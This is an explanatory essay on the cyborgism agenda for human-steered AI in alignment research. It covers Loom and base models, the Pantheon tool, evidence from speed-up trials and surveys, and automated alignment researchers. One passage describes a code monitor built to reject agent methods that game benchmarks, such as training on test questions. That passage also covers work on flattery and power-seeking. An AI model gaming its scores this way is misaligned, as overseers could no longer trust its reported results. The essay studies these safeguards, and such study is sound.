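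Loom users have to adapt to the model, for instance by setting up a story that it will continue naturally. Dupuis and Vanhanen wanted Pantheon's users to concentrate on their own thoughts while the model adapted to them. Users could branch their thoughts into a tree, as in Loom, but they wrote most of the text themselves.

They had planned to build the daemons from base models and spent a lot of time writing prompts for characters with interesting personalities. Some of these characters worked fairly well until a real user tried them. The user's notes looked nothing like the prompt, so the characters always collapsed into "chaotic nonsense". It was also hard to invent a situation in which a character would have a reason to comment on someone's notes. In the released version, the daemons ran on OpenAI's chat models, and a base model only predicted what the user might write next.

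This is a serious problem for the original proposal. *Cyborgism* presented a base model's sensitivity to small changes in the text as an advantage, because it makes the model easy to redirect. It may be an advantage for someone like janus, who had spent months learning to write text that a base model would continue well, but it makes the model unusable as a companion for someone who just wants to write down their thoughts.

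The chat models had the opposite fault and tended to repeat themselves, so Dupuis and Vanhanen told the daemons to prefer surprising comments. One early user opened the hidden steps and thought many of the discarded questions were better than the ones the daemons had chosen. Those questions were obvious, but people sometimes need obvious questions. Dupuis and Vanhanen had also noticed this and called the preference for surprise a crude fix. They suggested that future versions might combine chat and base models, using a base model to add variety.

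They also made the code public because they had concluded that the possible harms were minimal. This was a change from the secrecy that Dupuis and janus had considered in 2023, but a note-taking program that sends text to a widely available chat model gives capabilities researchers little they didn't already have. Dupuis and Vanhanen had used Pantheon for brainstorming, keeping a journal and working through personal problems, and found it especially good for starting to write when the page was empty. They didn't measure whether it improved anyone's research.

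### Where the people went

Dupuis and Vanhanen later founded Mosaic Labs. According to Dupuis, its discussion platform, Nexus, is meant to help groups reason better. It is designed for about 20 to 50 people, who post their beliefs and react to each other's. The Civic Tech Field Guide says that a language model arranges these beliefs on a map by meaning and that Nexus highlights the most surprising ones. A belief counts as surprising if people who usually agree are divided over it, or if people who usually disagree both accept it.

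Nexus keeps one principle of cyborgism, since people supply the beliefs and judgements and the model only organises them. But it isn't specifically for alignment research, and users don't have to steer a base model.

Janus went on to study how tuned models behave, especially Anthropic's Claude models, and later worked with a group called Anima Labs. *Cyborgism* argued that close contact with a model teaches people things about it that they would otherwise miss. Janus has applied that idea to tuned models, which the post advised researchers not to build.

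In 2023 Conjecture, where Leahy had coined the name "cyborgism", focused on a different proposal called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build AI systems that reason roughly as people do, on the theory that such systems are less likely to do something extreme. As ukc10014 understood it, a system of this kind would consist of several language models, each no more capable than a person, connected to ordinary software and restricted in how far they could plan. People should then be able to understand and predict the whole system. Like cyborgism, this plan avoids giving a single powerful model control over a long task, but it replaces the human's part with software. Conjecture had not explained in much detail what this software would do. By the end of 2024 it was calling its agenda "cognitive software" and had made a programming language for it, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety,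 2024* (2024).

Other people continued to design interfaces for thinking with AI. Groundless describes a project at the 2025 AI Safety Camp in which about 20 people, more than Dupuis's team had in 2023, built eight prototypes of what they called live interfaces. LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* includes several posts on the ideas behind this project but remains a stub.

### Access to base models

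Cyborgism depended on companies continuing to offer base models. In March 2023, a month after *Cyborgism* appeared, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing code-davinci-002, but kept it available to researchers after they objected. In January 2024 it shut down the original GPT-3 models, including the davinci model that janus had used. It offered davinci-002 as a replacement base model. In June 2023, ukc10014 had suggested trying a base GPT-4 for philosophy, "if such a thing exists", but OpenAI never released one to the public.

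Models with downloadable weights partly solved this problem. In July 2024, the month Pantheon came out, Meta released Llama 3.1 in both base and tuned versions. Anyone who downloads such a model can keep it, whatever its maker decides later. But the largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people therefore have to use a smaller model or pay another company to run the large one.

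By late 2026, a researcher could easily find a base model far stronger than GPT-3. But the companies with the strongest models offered the public only tuned versions, so choosing a base model usually meant giving up some capability for more varied output. Changing models was also a particular problem for cyborgs, because a prompt that took weeks to perfect for one base model may not work on the next. The general skill of steering probably carries over.

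Limited access to base models probably slowed the method's spread. Dupuis and Vanhanen did have access, but they gave base models a smaller role in Pantheon because the characters stopped working properly when given ordinary notes.

### Agents as the normal research tool

The field's attention shifted to other work. Perhaps six people were working on cyborgism full-time at the end of 2023. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still had an entry for the agenda, but gave no estimate of its staff or funding and listed Pantheon as its only output that year. The agenda's own authors wrote the only critique listed in the entry. The review estimated that between 10 and 50 people were working on automated alignment research, and named Thibodeau, who had started out building tools to assist humans, as one of them. In 2025, Arb Research, which produces the review each year, estimated that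 more than 500 people were improving base models' behaviour through further training, most of them at AI companies.

The people who proposed cyborgism do not seem to have published their own verdict on it. The six-post series that sets out the agenda, also called *Cyborgism*, ends with the second part of ukc10014's essay, from June 2023.

Meanwhile, tuned models working as agents became the normal AI tool for research. Another team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp had studied how scientists used AI and found tools for parts of the work, but no model that could do research autonomously. Since then, Claude Code, Elicit's agent and the AI researchers built by Kirchner's team have taken on much longer stretches of work.

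A simple calculation shows why agents were so attractive. Suppose a project has 100 steps, a model needs one minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to read the options and choose. The agent finishes in 100 minutes and the cyborg in 1,100. A model ten times faster cuts the agent's time to 10 minutes, a 90% reduction, but the cyborg's only to 1,010, a reduction of about 8%. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because someone has to check its work at the end, and a mistake in the third step may have spoiled the 97 that follow. But where a computer can do the checking, as with much programming, the agent keeps most of its lead.

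Dupuis and janus had foreseen this pressure to hand over more of the steering, so the success of agents doesn't refute their claim that agents are dangerous. It doesn't confirm the claim either, because they worried that people would eventually lose control, and a tool can become popular whether or not it is safe.

"Cyborgism" warned that a model able to replace researchers might already be close to dangerous, and this warning has held up less well. Agents now do substantial parts of empirical alignment research, and people have not lost control of them. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the prediction, in which models become dangerous almost as soon as they become helpful. It is much weaker evidence about agents that could do the conceptual work, which people still mostly do themselves.

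The practical advice to leave base models untuned and learn to steer them has fared worst. Few people followed it, those who did recorded little alignment research that depended on it, and Dupuis's own next tool relied mainly on tuned models. But nobody appears to have properly tested the advice on the work it was meant for. In a proper test, experienced Loom users and researchers using a current agent would work on the same conceptual problem, and experts would judge the ideas without knowing which group produced them.

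## How much human-steered AI speeds up research

Without such a test, people who argued about cyborgism in 2023 had to guess how much it could speed up research. Wentworth thought a doubling was plausible and a speedup of five to ten times was optimistic, counting only the steps that limit progress on the hard problems of alignment. A tool might make someone write or code five to ten times faster without affecting those steps. He compared such tools to Google search, which is helpful but did not make researchers 100 times more productive.

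A commenter on *Cyborgism* said they would be "very surprised" if the method sped up research by even 50%. They thought the human would limit the speed, just as a cake has to bake for half an hour no matter how many people mix the batter. Someone replied that AI agents would eventually outperform human-steered AI, but that nobody knew how much human-steered AI could do before then.

### Amdahl's law

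The commenter was relying on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. Suppose a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a researcher takes 30 days to choose an experiment and 2 days to code it, coding is about 6% of the work. A tool that makes coding instant cuts the total from 32 days to 30, so the overall speedup *S* is only 1.07. A tool that made the choosing 10% faster would save more time, about 2.7 days.

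Even a tool that makes some tasks instant has to cover at least a third of the work to reach the 50% gain that the commenter doubted. Doubling the speed requires covering at least half of the work, and a tenfold speedup requires 90%. The share that a tool can cover varies between researchers. One programmer in the AI Safety Camp survey spent 70–75% of their time on code, so a tool that made coding three times faster would nearly double the speed of their research. Wentworth's doubling may be realistic for some researchers, while the commenter is right about others.

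The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, and they may not. If coding takes an hour, a researcher might try five rough experiments to see which is informative instead of deliberating for a month. The coding tool would then also shorten the time needed to choose an experiment, and the estimate of 1.07 would be too low. But people may instead spend the time they save on work that is easy for AI and not very important.

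### A lead that may not last

Being a bottleneck is acceptable as long as the person contributes something the AI can't. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post from the ACS research group that appeared in the same month as *Cyborgism*, argues that this can be true for a time in each field. It describes three periods:

- **Human period:** People clearly outperform AI, which may help a little.
- **Cyborg period:** People and AI have different strengths, so a team of both outperforms either one alone.
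- **AI period:** AI outperforms people, whose contribution is negligible or even harmful.

In February 2023, the post put alignment research in the human period, programming and trading in the cyborg period, and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. It argued that even a brief cyborg period could be decisive, because people would have more power than before and a better idea of what very advanced AI looks like, and would probably make the key decisions about deploying it. It recommended practising in teams with AI before that period arrived, and mentioned *Cyborgism* as a good example.

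The post cites chess as one precedent, saying it went through a cyborg period before programs became dominant, but commenters disagreed about whether that period was over. One pointed to correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move with a program's help. They argued that a team can't be worse than its program, because the human can always play the program's move. Someone replied that a human who only does this contributes nothing, and guessed that $1 million of extra computing would help more than the best human partner.

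Another comment explained that listening to a human would make the team worse if the human's advice were worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases and nobody could reliably identify the other 0.1%. It said a field has reached the AI period when moving one dollar of a project's hypothetical $1,000 budget from AI to human labour makes the result worse.

The commenter who first questioned the chess example asked for clear evidence that humans no longer help at chess, and nobody produced any. Chess is an easy case because every game has a result. If people can't settle the question there, they will find it much harder to tell when a human stops being useful in conceptual research.

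### Experiments on teams of people and AI

In many other fields, researchers have compared such teams with people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, so that results from tests with different scales can be compared.

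On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI, the team on average beat both of them (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

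This fits the three periods well and is encouraging for cyborgism in conceptual alignment research, provided people are still better at it than AI. But few of these experiments resembled work with Loom. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, and they usually saw the AI's answer before making the final decision. When people had to create something, the teams did slightly better than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = 0.19), but that figure comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero.

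Most of that AI was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35), so better models had not eliminated the problem. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as ukc10014 did by using a base model for ideas and planning the argument personally. But those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

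Dupuis and janus might reasonably object that the participants had no practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies lacked features that would help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback tended to show better teamwork, though the evidence is tentative. Janus had months of practice with GPT-3, far more than participants in a typical experiment. But people learn from practice when to trust a model only if they find out when it was wrong, and in alignment theory finding out can take years.

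### Trials with software developers

The most careful measurements of speed come from programming. In the first half of 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a likely range of 2% to 39% longer, as restated in METR (2026).

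The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach (2026), who calls the difference between this belief and the measured slowdown a perception gap of 39 points. METR (2025) considered the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. This misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about testimony, including janus's account of Loom.

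METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

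If developers withhold the few tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to about 42, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the two large tasks, the measured saving is only 4%. METR also had trouble measuring time when people ran several agents at once and worked on something else while waiting. It called its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

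Even a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up a whole project. According to Dubach, writing code makes up 25–35% of software development. Doubling the speed of 30% of the work makes the whole project only about 1.18 times as fast.

### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys reach more people and give higher estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times faster. For the value of their work, the median answer was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

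METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long the same week's work would have taken without AI, the academic is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times faster. But the academic would never have made the website without AI, and it may matter very little to the research.

The lower figures may also be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial at about that time found a slowdown among a different group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of the groups it compared, perhaps because they knew about the trial. They may also be the closest group in the survey to alignment researchers,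 since METR studies the risks of AI systems.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a gain of roughly 20%. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Amdahl's law predicts such a bottleneck when AI speeds up generating hypotheses but not testing them. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which would be a bad sign for alignment, a young field that may need unusual ones.

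Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most on tasks it already did well, not on the problems they considered hardest. This supports Wentworth's suspicion that tools tend to help with steps that were not holding people back.

The same study estimated that if scientists made full use of current AI, it could take over 27% to 52% of the hours that a new piece of research requires, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article. By Amdahl's law, removing 38% of the hours makes research about 1.6 times faster. For computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, the article gives a factor of 1.96. These are scenarios, and nobody has observed gains of this size across a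 field.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when working out a specific question they usually supplied the idea and had the AI refine or evaluate it. They asked for a clarification, check or revision after only about a third of requests. Loom users make a choice after every paragraph, so most of the scientists were steering far less closely than a cyborg would.

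### Staff at AI companies

Companies that build AI have the best access to it. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. But more experiments are useful only if people choose good ones.

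For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

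Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Also, the index measures how quickly models improve, not how much faster each researcher works.

The table converts the main results to a common scale, where 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast. The ranges for the trials are in brackets.

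| Evidence | Group | Type | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 16 developers | Measured | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR's second trial | 10 returning developers | Measured, with strong selection | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| METR's second trial | 47 new developers | Measured, with strong selection | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 scientists | Self-reported time, assuming a 40-hour week | About 1.2 |
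| Anthropic's staff survey | 132 engineers | Self-reported productivity | 1.5 |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers | Self-reported value | 1.4–2 |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers | Self-reported speed | 3 |
| METR at Anthropic | One company's models | Estimated from benchmarks | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

All the factors above 1.3 come from self-reports or from an estimate for a whole company. The measured results are also older, and models improved greatly between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, so these results don't show that AI still saves developers only a few per cent.

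The estimate for Anthropic matters for differential acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it made capabilities research at the company about 1.7 times faster, and alignment research would have to speed up by the same factor to keep pace. If AI makes a conceptual researcher only 1.2 times faster, that researcher will finish about 30% less work before AI becomes dangerous than if neither field had used AI. This calculation treats progress on benchmarks as progress towards danger, which is debatable. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment researchers, so there is no way to tell whether they are keeping up.

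### What automated alignment researchers achieved

The autonomous route does have results from alignment research itself. The AI researchers that Chen and colleagues built worked on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, as follows:

1. Four AI agents read the existing research and wrote a shared survey of it.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
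3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The automated researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.
5. The score and code went to a shared forum, and the researchers tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 50%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified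 any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in nearly every case.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test or revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

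The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing used for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours each cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the automated researchers chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so having a person set the initial direction brought no noticeable benefit, at least on problems with a clear score. Human ideas may still have helped, since all the runs drew on research that people had published. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of a person who intervenes at every step, as Loom users do.

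Two additional runs of the experiment automated the rejecting that janus did by hand. The automated researchers rejected their own proposals until a language model judged one novel enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while human ideas were rated 36 and 41. In the main runs, the variety of ideas declined slightly while the scores rose. Variety seems to matter less than Dupuis and janus expected when a benchmark can identify the best idea.

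People still set up the search by deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to study, selecting and validating the benchmarks, setting limits on damage to other abilities, and writing the rules for the monitor. The choice of benchmarks was crucial, because methods that the automated researchers developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, AI should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

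Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose people need 40 days to prepare the benchmarks for a new problem and 10 days to find a good method, and automation reduces the 10 days to 2. The project then takes 42 days instead of 50, which is 1.19 times as fast. But the benchmarks can be reused, so the next search for a method on the same problem is five times as fast. Conceptual research rarely reaches the stage where people can search for methods using existing benchmarks, because much of the difficulty is in working out what to measure.

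### What a fair test would need

None of these studies tested Loom-style work or Ought's method on alignment problems. A test of Loom would have to separate the effect of the interface from that of the model, since janus changed both. Some participants would use a tree of continuations and others an ordinary chat window, each with either a base model or a tuned one. The test would also need to include an AI agent working alone for comparison. Otherwise it could show that people do better with AI, as most experiments do, but not that the person contributes anything.

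Ought's method needs a different test. Organisers could plant flaws in alignment arguments and ask researchers to find them, with some reading the whole argument and others checking it as a series of small questions. These researchers would not know the answers, unlike the developers in Ought's own experiments with Elicit.

Either test would need about 64 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *g* = 0.5. Four groups would require around 250 people, which was most of the technical field in 2022. If every participant instead worked under both of two conditions, about 35 could be enough to compare them, assuming that people who do well under one also tend to do well under the other. Few people have much experience with Loom, so the organisers would have to train most participants first.

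METR's trials suggest that participants in similar trials should commit to tasks before they know which tools they will have, and that the pay should be high enough that they finish the tasks they are assigned to do without AI. Participants should also estimate their own speed-up, so that readers can judge how far to trust other users' testimony.

Scoring conceptual work would remain the hardest part, because even expert judges may prefer a persuasive idea to a correct one. One solution is to use unpublished proposals that their authors abandoned after finding a specific flaw. The organisers could then check whether participants found the same flaw, and neither the participants nor the models would have seen the answer.
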